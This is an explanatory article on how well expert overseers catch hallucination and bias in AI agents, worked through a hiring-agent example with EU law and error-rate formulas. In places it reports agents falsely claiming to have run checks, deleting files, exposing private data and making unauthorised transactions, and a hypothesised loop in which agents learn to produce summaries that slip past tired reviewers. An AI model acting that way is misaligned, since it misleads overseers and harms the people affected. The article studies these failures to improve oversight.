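# How well human experts catch bias and hallucination when they oversee AI agents

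## What expert oversight of an AI agent is

Expert oversight of an AI agent means that a person with professional training checks, corrects, stops or approves the work of a software system that carries out tasks largely by itself. Hospitals, law firms, recruiters, public agencies and software companies use it as a safeguard, mainly against false output and decisions that unfairly disadvantage some groups. Before modern AI, researchers had already spent decades studying the people who supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Legislators have since begun to require such oversight for AI, above all in the European Union's AI Act.

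### The terms, and an example

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out several steps with tools to reach a goal a person has set. The tools can be search engines, databases, email programs or anything else that software can operate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for agents that write software, and excludes programs that only auto-complete a line of code.

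Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a trainee scheme, 1,000 from women and 1,000 from men, and uses an AI agent for the first sift. For each application, the agent opens the CV, looks up the candidate's qualifications in a professional register, compares the findings with the job description and writes a half-page summary. It then either puts the candidate on the interview list or sends a rejection email, and a recruiter is responsible for the result.

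The recruiter is the overseer, the person whose job is to check, correct, stop or approve what the AI system does. The recruiter is also an expert, meaning an overseer with professional training in the task under review. An IT technician who watches the same agent's error logs is an overseer but not an expert in judging applicants. In TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor adds that the overseer needs enough authority to override the system's decisions, which excludes a junior assistant who may only forward the agent's list.

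A hallucination is false or invented content that an AI system presents as fact. In the example, a summary might list a degree that isn't in the candidate's CV. The term also covers an agent's false reports of its own work, such as a statement that it checked a register when it didn't.

Algorithmic bias occurs when a system consistently treats groups of people differently in a way the task does not justify. If an agent wrongly rejects one woman, that is an error, but it is evidence of bias only if comparable men generally fare better. An agent that selects job applicants for fluent German will reject more people who grew up speaking another language, but this is bias only if the job doesn't need fluent German.

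An override happens when the recruiter rejects or changes the agent's output. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer notices and corrects. If the agent gets 200 files wrong and the recruiter corrects 120 of them, the catch rate is 60%. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer changes into wrong ones. A recruiter who makes 90 of the 1,800 correct files wrong has a false override rate of 5%. In ordinary work nobody has a full list of the agent's mistakes, so researchers often plant errors in the material, called seeded errors, and count how many the overseer finds.

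A low catch rate can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. The opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's suggestion even when following it would give better results.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity by people whom an organisation has assigned and trained for it, and measures its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper distinguishes three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next level is error detection, where the person has to recognise inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, where the person intervenes when outputs are wrong and leaves the right ones alone,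 so that the person and the system together perform better than either would alone. Other researchers call this complementarity, and it depends on the person and the system making different mistakes.

The TechDispatch definitions also distinguish "meaningful" from "effective" oversight. The two overlap, but "meaningful" stresses the person's position (real involvement, with the power to act) and "effective" stresses the result (less harm, fairer and more reliable decisions). The recruiter might have full formal authority and plenty of time, and still miss most of the errors.

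### How an agent differs from a score or a chatbot

Much of the research on oversight concerns systems simpler than agents, and the recruiter's task would differ with each kind of system. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace how the overseer's task has grown harder with each generation of systems.

A risk score gives the recruiter one number per candidate, say 72 out of 100. The recruiter may not know how the software arrived at 72, but has only one output to agree or disagree with. A chatbot asked to summarize a CV could write many acceptable summaries, so the recruiter has no single correct answer to compare its summary against, and any sentence may contain something made up. Still, the recruiter has the CV at hand, and nothing happens to the candidate until the recruiter acts.

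An agent takes many steps between the request and the result, and an error in one step can carry through to later ones. For example, the agent might misread a date in the CV, infer an eighteen-month gap in employment, rank the candidate lower because of it, and give "inconsistent work history" as the reason in its summary. The summary would still be coherent, so to find the error the recruiter would have to trace it back to the step where it arose. The record of those steps also contains the agent's plans, searches, search settings and long passages of intermediate reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents generate such material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it.

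Agents also take actions, which a later correction may not undo. If an agent sends a rejection email by mistake, the candidate may have accepted another offer by the time a correction arrives the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues collect examples from other settings, including agents that deleted files without notice, made private data public and carried out unauthorised financial transactions. They conclude that people have to assess an agent's operations while it runs, because reviewing only the output comes too late or misses too much. This is hard to dispute for actions that nobody can undo, but less clear for a summary that sits in a queue until Monday, since a careful review of the record afterwards might work just as well.

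An overseer also has to check what an agent writes about its own work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "tool hallucination", in which an agent invokes a tool that does not exist, runs a real one with the wrong settings, or misrepresents the result. Suppose the professional register was offline and the search returned an error, yet the agent's summary reads "registration confirmed". A recruiter who compares the summary with the CV will find nothing wrong, since the candidate did list a registration. Only the search log or a second search would expose the problem. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed knew from their daily work that an agent's account can differ from its actions. The agent's report is therefore poor evidence that its other outputs are sound.

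### Where the expert can stand

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight work.

The earliest is a priori control, which takes place before the agent receives its task. The developers set how much the agent could do without asking, listed things it must never delete, banned certain code libraries and maintained a file of standing instructions. The recruiter could similarly block the agent from sending rejections without approval, limit its searches to the professional register and remove names and photographs from the files.

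The next step is co-planning, in which the person and the agent work out an approach together. Developers reviewed draft plans, broke large tasks into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the hardest fragment of code themselves to guide the agent. In the hiring case, the agent might propose a list of selection criteria, and the recruiter might strike out "continuous employment", knowing that it would count against people who took time off to care for children. That bias is probably easiest to prevent at this stage, because the recruiter only has to delete one line of a plan rather than find the same fault in hundreds of separate decisions later.

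Real-time monitoring means following the agent's action log or reasoning while it works, and pausing or stopping it when it goes wrong. The recruiter might see that it is searching another country's register and stop it. Post hoc review covers everything the person does with the finished product. Developers read the changed code, ran tests, had a second language model assess the result, and sent the work back with new instructions. The recruiter would check each summary against the CV.

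Applying this scheme to other professions calls for caution. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the chronological order comes partly from their questions, and Dhanorkar and colleagues call the scheme an organising device. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company as the researchers. Developers can also run the code to see whether it works, whereas no test will tell the recruiter that a rejected candidate would have done well. The four positions exist in any workflow, but the last is much weaker where nobody can test the result.

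Policy documents and company guidelines more often describe the human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "over the loop". Mitchell and colleagues use "in the loop" for any arrangement in which people take an active part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace the phrase to separate origins in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The human authorises an action in the weapons tradition, but in machine learning may only supply reactions that become training data.

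Writers who contrast the three phrases usually mean something narrower by them. With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval before it acts. With a person on the loop, it acts unless the person intervenes. "Over the loop" is the least settled phrase, and tends to describe someone who sets goals and limits and looks at overall results without following individual cases. A practical test is to ask what happens to an agent's emails if the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the agent sends none of them. With a person on or over the loop, it sends them all, but only the person on the loop was supposed to be watching as they went out.

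The four forms of oversight work differ in when the person does the checking, so they only partly match the loops. A priori control and co-planning suit a person over the loop, and real-time monitoring suits a person on it. Post hoc review can belong to any of the three. If the rejection waits for the recruiter's signature, reviewing the finished summary puts the recruiter in the loop. Once the rejection email has gone out, the same review can only help the next candidate or repair the damage to this one.

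### One file, the whole batch, and the rules

An overseer who is well placed to intervene is still of little use if they watch the wrong thing. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers according to what people watch and what they can change. In real-time oversight, a person monitors individual outputs and can correct or stop them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, a person tracks the system's behaviour over many cases and can recalibrate, retrain or redesign it. In compliance oversight, a person checks the operation against laws and contracts and can enforce them.

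Their own worked example also comes from hiring, though with a simpler system than the agent above. The system, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, transcribes video interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound leads to bad transcripts, which are even worse when English is not the applicant's first language, and a bad transcript can lower the score. The work then divides as follows.

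| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Transcription errors and sound quality for one applicant | Ignore the score and judge the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Fairness measures and shifts in scores between groups | Warn the others, or stop the system |
| Compliance | Compliance officers | Whether reported problems are real fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the system, propose a remedy |

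One person can fill several of these roles. Writing them down was itself useful in the hiring case, because it helped Gaube and colleagues notice that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

The division matters because detecting hallucination and detecting bias require different evidence. If a summary mentions a master's degree that isn't on the CV, the recruiter can find the error in a few minutes by checking that one file, and can be almost certain of the result. A recruiter can rarely detect bias from one file, because the reason it gives for rejecting a woman may well sound sensible, and the file doesn't show how the agent treated comparable men.

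The arithmetic is worth doing once. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, take up an example in which the company that supplies a hiring system sets its own fairness threshold: the selection rate of a minority group should be at least 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get an interview. The ratio is

$$\frac{3/10}{4/10} = 0.75,$$

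which falls below the threshold. But the whole difference is one invitation. Suppose the agent in fact gave every candidate, woman or man, the same 35% chance. In batches of this size the women would still end up with fewer invitations than the men about 41% of the time, by luck alone. With a hundred of each, a gap of ten invitations or more in the men's favour would come up in about 8% of batches. With a thousand of each, as in the trainee scheme, a result of 300 against 400 or worse would occur less than once in 500,000. The ratio is 0.75 in all three cases, and only in the last does it say much about the agent.

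A recruiter could read all 2,000 files with full attention, correct every invented degree, and still miss a serious bias. Gaube and colleagues name the availability of information as the first precondition of successful monitoring, and no single file contains the information needed to detect the bias. TechDispatch describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because it is the last chance to step in before a decision takes effect. That holds for a false statement about one candidate, but real-time oversight helps against bias mostly when someone else has already looked at the totals and told the recruiter what to watch for.

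Statistics alone, however, do not settle whether a selection is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that an overseer may see the 0.75 and still judge the selection fair, and that the supplier's threshold does not bind an overseer whose duty is to protect fundamental rights. EU non-discrimination law has so far relied less on numbers than on context and judicial intuition. Someone who knows the job has to judge whether it requires the criterion behind the gap. Hiring expertise therefore belongs in the systemic layer alongside technical expertise.

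Bias is sometimes visible in a single file, as when a summary lists a candidate's pregnancy as a risk. Hallucinations can also follow a pattern. If the agent invents employment gaps more often in CVs from abroad, a reviewer can check each gap against the CV, but can see the bias against foreign applicants only by counting the invented gaps across many files.

### What European law requires

Two European laws directly affect the recruiter. The AI Act regulates the system and the arrangements around it, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the person the decision is about.

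Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For remote biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The article does not set a catch rate or any other measure of how well overseers must perform.

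Laux and Ruschemeier explain that Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They see a mismatch in how responsibilities are divided, because Article 14 gives the provider the duty concerning automation bias, while the deployer controls workload, time pressure and training, which also affect that bias.

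None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review notes that Annex III includes employment, so the December 2027 date applies to the hiring agent. If the agent is on the market before then, the rules will apply to a private employer's use of it only once its design changes significantly.

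The same amendment removes an obstacle to looking for bias. An employer that wants to compare selection rates by ethnicity, for example, needs to know the candidates' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. European Union law previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers.

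Article 22 of the GDPR, which is already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. A 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice makes it doubtful that an employer can satisfy the article just by having a recruiter sign off the agent's list. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and whether its credit score counted as an automated decision when a bank decided on the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that it does if the final decision rests decisively on the score, even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, an employer could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still breach the GDPR if the recruiter in practice invites whomever the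 agent recommends. It is also disputed whether legal duties of this kind improve decisions.

The wording of Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed revising it as part of a wider reform of the EU's digital laws. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that revision. The governments announced their agreed position on the reform on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the other EU institutions, as reported in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until those talks produce a law, the existing article determines the legal effect of the recruiter's signature.

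## When human review lowers the error rate and when it does not

An overseer who checks an AI system's work removes some of its errors and adds a few new ones. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. To tell whether review lowers the error rate, an organisation therefore needs to know how often the system is wrong before review, what share of those errors reviewers catch, and how often reviewers make correct outputs wrong.

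Call the system's error rate $e$, the catch rate $c$ and the false override rate $s$. The overseer misses a share $1-c$ of the system's errors, which leaves $e(1-c)$. The overseer also turns a share $s$ of the correct outputs into wrong ones, which adds $(1-e)s$. The error rate after review is

$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)s.$$

Review helps only if $e'$ is smaller than $e$, which means

$$\frac{e}{1-e} > \frac{s}{c}.$$

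The recruiter in the trainee scheme caught 60% of the errors and wrongly overrode 5% of the correct files, so the error rate drops from 10% to 8.5%. The catches alone would have lowered it to 4%, but the false overrides add 4.5 percentage points, which undoes three quarters of the gain.

Suppose an overseer catches 40% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 7.8%. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, the same overseer raises the error rate to about 3.2%. Review lowers the error rate only when the system is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time.

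In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If the experts had overridden every output they disagreed with, and every override of a correct output had introduced an error, review would have lowered the error rate only when more than 18.5% of the AI's outputs were wrong. This figure is rough because the experts often recognised a bad output without changing their own rating.

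Some theoretical work leaves out false overrides. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) assumes that a reviewer either corrects the system's error or lets it stand, which is the formula above with $s = 0$. Under that assumption, review can never raise the error rate, and the only argument against it is its cost.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, which is true of few real tasks. If a missed error does ten times as much damage as a wrong override, the break-even error rate in the example drops from 4.8% to 0.5%. A hospital could then reasonably have doctors keep reviewing a system that is wrong 2% of the time, even though they would introduce more errors than they corrected.

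### Two kinds of disagreement

Researchers on complementarity use the same two quantities under other names. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compare a person's answer with the system's answer to the same question and define

$$\Omega = \Pr(\text{person right, system wrong}), \qquad R = \Pr(\text{person wrong, system right}).$$

They call $\Omega$ the opportunity and $R$ the risk. If the overseer sees the system's output and has the last word, $\Omega$ equals $ec$ and $R$ equals $(1-e)s$, so review lowers the error rate exactly when the opportunity exceeds the risk. In the example with 10% errors, the opportunity is 4% and the risk is 1.8%.

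Someone who always knew whether to believe the system or the person could do better still. They would beat the system by $\Omega$ and the person by $R$, so their gain over the better of the two would be the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$. Complementarity therefore requires some cases where only the person is right, some where only the system is right, and a way to tell them apart when they occur. On safety tasks, Shi and colleagues found an opportunity ($\Omega$) of 12.7% and a risk ($R$) of 15.5% with one model, so choosing correctly between the two could have helped a lot, but always trusting the person would not have.

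### When the system keeps improving

Rearranging the formula shows what happens as the system gets better:

$$e' = s + e(1 - c - s).$$

As $e$ approaches zero, the error rate after review approaches $s$. If an overseer spoils 2% of correct outputs, even a perfect system will end up with 2% errors. If the system is wrong 0.5% of the time and the overseer catches 40% of its errors, review more than quadruples the error rate, to 2.3%. For review to lower the error rate in that case, the overseer would have to spoil fewer than about one in 500 correct outputs.

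Better systems can still need safeguards. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still go up by half. An organisation can therefore have less reason to have a person reread each output even though its total number of errors has risen.

The calculation keeps $c$ and $s$ fixed while $e$ falls, but real overseers probably change their behaviour when the system changes. Both $c$ and $s$ are likely to fall too, for reasons discussed below that matter more than the arithmetic.

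### Small errors over twenty steps

An agent's error rate per step can look excellent while its error rate per task is poor. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each step goes wrong with probability 2% regardless of what happened in the others, and one wrong step is enough to spoil the result. The share of spoiled tasks is

$$1 - (1-0.02)^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. One error can cause others later on, so errors tend to cluster in fewer tasks. The share of tasks that fail could range from 2%, if all errors fall in the same tasks, to 40%, if no task has more than one. Agents also sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

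Under the same assumptions, the overseer with a 40% catch rate and a 2% false override rate would raise the share of spoiled tasks from 33% to 47% by approving or changing every step, because the 2% error rate per step is below the break-even point. A single review of the finished task would lower the share to 21%.

That comparison overstates how well the final review works, because finding one wrong step in a record of 20 is harder than judging a step on its own. The final review also comes too late to stop a rejection email that the agent sent in step 12. Even so, frequent approval requests are not automatically safer. When tasks are long, human review also remains worthwhile at lower error rates per step. With 20 steps, the error rate per task falls below 4.8% only once the error rate per step is below about 0.24%.

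### When review widens a gap between groups

A recruiter can reduce errors for everyone and still make the selection less fair. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 10% of suitable candidates in group A and 20% in group B. The table shows the wrongful rejections after review. In the first two cases, the recruiter only reverses rejections. In the third, the recruiter also rejects some suitable group B candidates whom the agent had accepted.

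| Review | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Catch rate 40% in both groups | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| Catch rate 50% in A, 20% in B | 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| Catch rate 40% in both, false override rate 5% in B only | 6% | 16% | 10 points |

With equal catch rates, the gap shrinks to 6 points, but candidates in group B are still twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. A recruiter who catches 40% of the errors in group A would have to catch 70% in group B to make the two groups equal. If the recruiter catches 50% in group A and 20% in group B, both groups are better off, but the gap grows. In general, ignoring false overrides, review narrows the gap only if the recruiter corrects more wrongful rejections per hundred candidates in the group that the agent treats worse.

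A recruiter may well catch fewer errors in that group, for example because they don't know foreign qualifications well enough to see that the agent has misread one, or because they share the prejudice the agent learned from past decisions. In the last row, a modest tendency to doubt accepted candidates from group B cancels the whole benefit. An organisation that reports only an overall catch rate would miss this. To detect it, the organisation would need to plant errors in files from both groups and count the results for each group separately.

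### The hours, and what a filter saves

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day, 2% of them wrong, and a reviewer spends three minutes on each. Review then takes 50 hours a day, which is about six full-time jobs. If the reviewers catch 40% of the errors, they find 8 of the 20, so each error caught takes more than six hours of review.

Suppose a filter picks out the 10% of outputs that look most doubtful, and these contain 70% of the errors. The overseer reads 100 outputs in 5 hours and catches, on average, 5.6 of the 14 errors in them. That is 70% of the errors the overseer would catch by reading every output, in a tenth of the time.

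The filter also changes whether review does harm. The error rate is 14% among the selected outputs, well above the break-even point, but 2% across all outputs, which is below it. With a false override rate of 2%, reviewers would leave about 32 wrong outputs a day if they checked everything and about 16 if they checked only the selected outputs, compared with 20 with no review.

However, a filter can miss some types of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement for American food assistance, where AI flags doubtful cases and people correct them. When reviewers fixed 60% of the real errors flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors, and when reviewers fixed all of them, 21 did. Adding ordinary review to the AI flags helped more than perfecting the reviewers, as 24 jurisdictions then reached the target even at the 60%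 rate. This is probably because the simulation includes types of error that AI never flags. An organisation with a filter should probably keep sending some unflagged outputs to its overseers.

### Learning when to hand over a case

A filter asks how likely the system is to be wrong, but it is no use sending a case to a person who is even more likely to be wrong. Learning to defer is a method for training a system to take both into account. In the standard version, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out, there are two parts. A classifier predicts the answer $y$ for a case $x$, and a "rejector" decides whether to use that prediction or the expert's answer $m$. The best rule is to hand the case to the expert when

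$$\Pr(m = y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_{k} \Pr(y = k \mid x).$$

The left side is the expert's chance of being right about this case, and the right side is the chance that the agent's most likely answer is correct. Suppose the agent gives a candidate with an unusual foreign degree a 70% chance of being suitable. The recruiter should decide if they are right about such candidates 85% of the time, but if they are right only 60% of the time, the agent should decide, even though it is only 70% confident.

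*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows why training the best possible classifier first and adding the rejector afterwards can fail. In its example there are two groups, and the expert already judges the larger one well. A classifier trained alone is trained to minimise its average error across both groups. It would be more useful if it specialised in the smaller group and left the larger one to the expert, but it can only learn to do so if the training takes the expert into account. In hiring, an agent whose training takes the recruiter into account might do best on the candidates the recruiter tends to misjudge.

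The rule needs a good estimate of the expert's reliability, which changes over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly recognised as healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They built a rejector that tracks the expert's recent record and sends them fewer cases when that record worsens. It beat the standard version in their tests, which used simulated experts.

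Expert time also limits human review. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) treats the cases sent to experts as a queue, so whether to hand over one more depends partly on how many are already waiting. The system also gets human feedback only on the cases it hands over, so it learns little about its errors on the cases it was confident enough to keep.

In the formal model, the expert's chance of being right doesn't depend on the system's answer. That fits reviews where the expert judges the case without seeing that answer. But in most human review of agents, the person reads what the agent produced before deciding whether to object.

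### Sensitivity and readiness to object

An overseer can reach a catch rate of 100% by objecting to everything, but this also raises the false override rate to 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal against noise, describes how the two rates are related. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight by distinguishing an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence for one.

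*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas. If catching an error counts as a hit and spoiling a correct output as a false alarm, they become

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(c) - \Phi^{-1}(s), \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(c) + \Phi^{-1}(s)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity is $d'$. The criterion $k$ measures how much evidence the overseer wants before objecting, and a high value means a reluctant overseer. For a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%, $d'$ is about 1.8. An overseer with the same sensitivity could trade one rate against the other:

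| Overseer with $d' = 1.8$ | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors after review if $e$ = 10% | Errors after review if $e$ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to object | 70% | 10% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| As in the earlier example | 40% | 2% | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Slow to object | 10% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.9% |

The quick objector catches the most errors but also does the most damage. The middle overseer does nearly as well as this sensitivity allows when the system is wrong 10% of the time, but objects far too readily when it is wrong only 2% of the time. An overseer who learned the job on an older, less accurate system may make the same mistake with its replacement.

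When the agent's error rate is 2%, the reviewer who is slow to object performs close to the best possible, catching one error in ten and lowering the rate to 1.9%. The organisation can therefore avoid the harm from reviewing a good system, but at this sensitivity it gains almost nothing from the review. To gain more, it has to make errors easier to see, for example by giving the recruiter the agent's search log. At a sensitivity of 3, a reviewer with a well-set threshold for objecting could cut the error rate from 2% to about 1.1%.

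A single accuracy score does not show whether reviewers have become better at spotting errors or are just objecting more often. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with AI models as overseers. When answers came with longer accounts of how they were produced, the models still caught nearly all planted errors, but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct answers to rejecting 96%. People may react quite differently, but an evaluation that counted only caught errors would miss an increase in rejected correct answers, whether the reviewers were people or models.

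The theory is harder to apply when the error is unfairness because, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If a recruiter overturns the rejection of a candidate who took three years off to care for a child, the override is a catch under a standard that forbids counting career breaks, but possibly a false override under one that allows it. Inaccuracy can also be difficult to identify. Laux and Ruschemeier note that for many decisions the true outcome will be hard or impossible to establish, and without it nobody can calculate the rate of catches or false overrides.

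### Why the catch rate should fall as systems improve

Part of the reason is ordinary good sense about time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who wants to minimise total working time, including the time somebody later spends on errors that got through. If an error is present, finding it takes $\kappa$ minutes on average. A missed error costs $D$ minutes later, and one found in time costs $R$ minutes to repair. The best checking time is

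$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{e}{e^{\dagger}}, \qquad e^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{D-R},$$

and below the error rate $e^{\dagger}$ the worker should not check at all. With Lijo's values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 if it gets through, that threshold is about 0.85%. At an error rate of 10% the worker should check for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of the errors. At 2%, the best choice is about 4 minutes and a catch rate of 58%. In both cases 0.85% of outputs end up wrong. Until the system is good enough to need no checking, its improvement saves time but doesn't make the final work any more accurate.

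This worker knows the true error rate. A worker who believes the system errs one-tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but causes about 33 minutes of extra work overall, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar result using a different model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. They find that a better AI always improves the joint result if people judge its ability correctly, but if people overrate it, they reduce their effort so much that a better AI can, over a certain range, make the joint result worse.

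Both are deductions from assumptions, but the assumption about effort has some experimental support. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they overrated their own judgement. So a person can check less and still fail to benefit from the AI's predictions.

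Yin and colleagues prove that if an employer pays reviewers for accurate results, the payment needed to keep them trying grows without limit as the system's errors become rare. In the simplest case, it is at least proportional to $1/e$, where $e$ is the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the minimum payment. This generalises an earlier result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a rational manager might prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for finding them, so that the reward depends on how many errors the employer plants. The theorem probably describes paid data labellers better than recruiters or physicians, few of whom work for piece rates and many of whom care about their candidates or patients regardless of pay. But salaried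 reviewers also have other work competing for their time.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even if they are trying hard. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in each block. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Having seven people vote made this worse, because when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is wrong even more often.

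The students were not experts and no AI was involved, so the figure doesn't apply directly to experts overseeing AI agents. The direction of the effect probably does. False alarms also became rarer, which is a partial consolation. As errors become rare, people move towards the bottom row of the table above, which makes the steep rise in errors described at the start of this section less likely in practice. More likely, the overseer changes almost nothing, and the error rate after review is about the same as before.

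Several other mechanisms also make reviewers less likely to catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues list anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. A recruiter who reads "inconsistent work history" at the top of a summary will read the CV with that in mind. Automation bias has a similar effect, and reviewers become complacent when a system has worked well for a long time. Watching for rare events is also tiring, and people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them.

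Not every overseer trusts AI too much. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* notes that both experts and lay people have shown algorithm aversion, and that no general estimate of overseers' reliability exists. It also cites experiments in which lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm, though the effect was weaker among people with forecasting expertise. An expert might therefore start out more sceptical than a layperson, but it is hard to stay sceptical through months of correct outputs.

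The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As an automated system does more, its operator practises the task less and knows less about the current situation. The operator then has to step in when the system fails, often at the hardest moments, with less skill than someone who had been doing the work all along. This loss of practice would lower sensitivity over months or years, whereas anchoring and lapses in vigilance could lower the catch rate on any given afternoon. A break or a change of shift would help with the short-term problem but would not restore lost skill.

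### Does supervising agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to follow long records, grant permissions and foresee consequences, while doing less and less of the underlying work. Over time, they argue, people lose the skill and critical judgement that oversight requires. They add that a feedback loop could form if developers train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes proper review even harder.

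Much of the evidence cited to show that overseeing AI agents may weaken people's skill, thinking and attention does not concern agents. The study cited for lost skill is an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI in colonoscopies, and the one cited for weaker thinking measured brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The source on boredom in supervisors is a 2013 study of people in charge of several unmanned vehicles, and the classic work on operators who lose track of the situation dates from 1995. The endoscopists and essay writers were also using AI to do a task, not supervising a system that does the task alone. Supervision might do more harm, because the person practises even less, or less harm, because checking work is also a kind of practice.

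The evidence on agents comes mostly from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, early work on how engineers engage with coding assistants, and developers' published accounts of their experience. These sources support the claim that supervising agents is tedious and that people take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. They can't show that the same people were better overseers a year earlier. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility.

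They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent acts and asks for authorisation, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. This is a good reason to expect oversight to stay hard, but it does little to show whether the job damages the people who do it. To find out, researchers would have to test the same overseers on work with planted errors before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

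## Experiments on correcting biased recommendations

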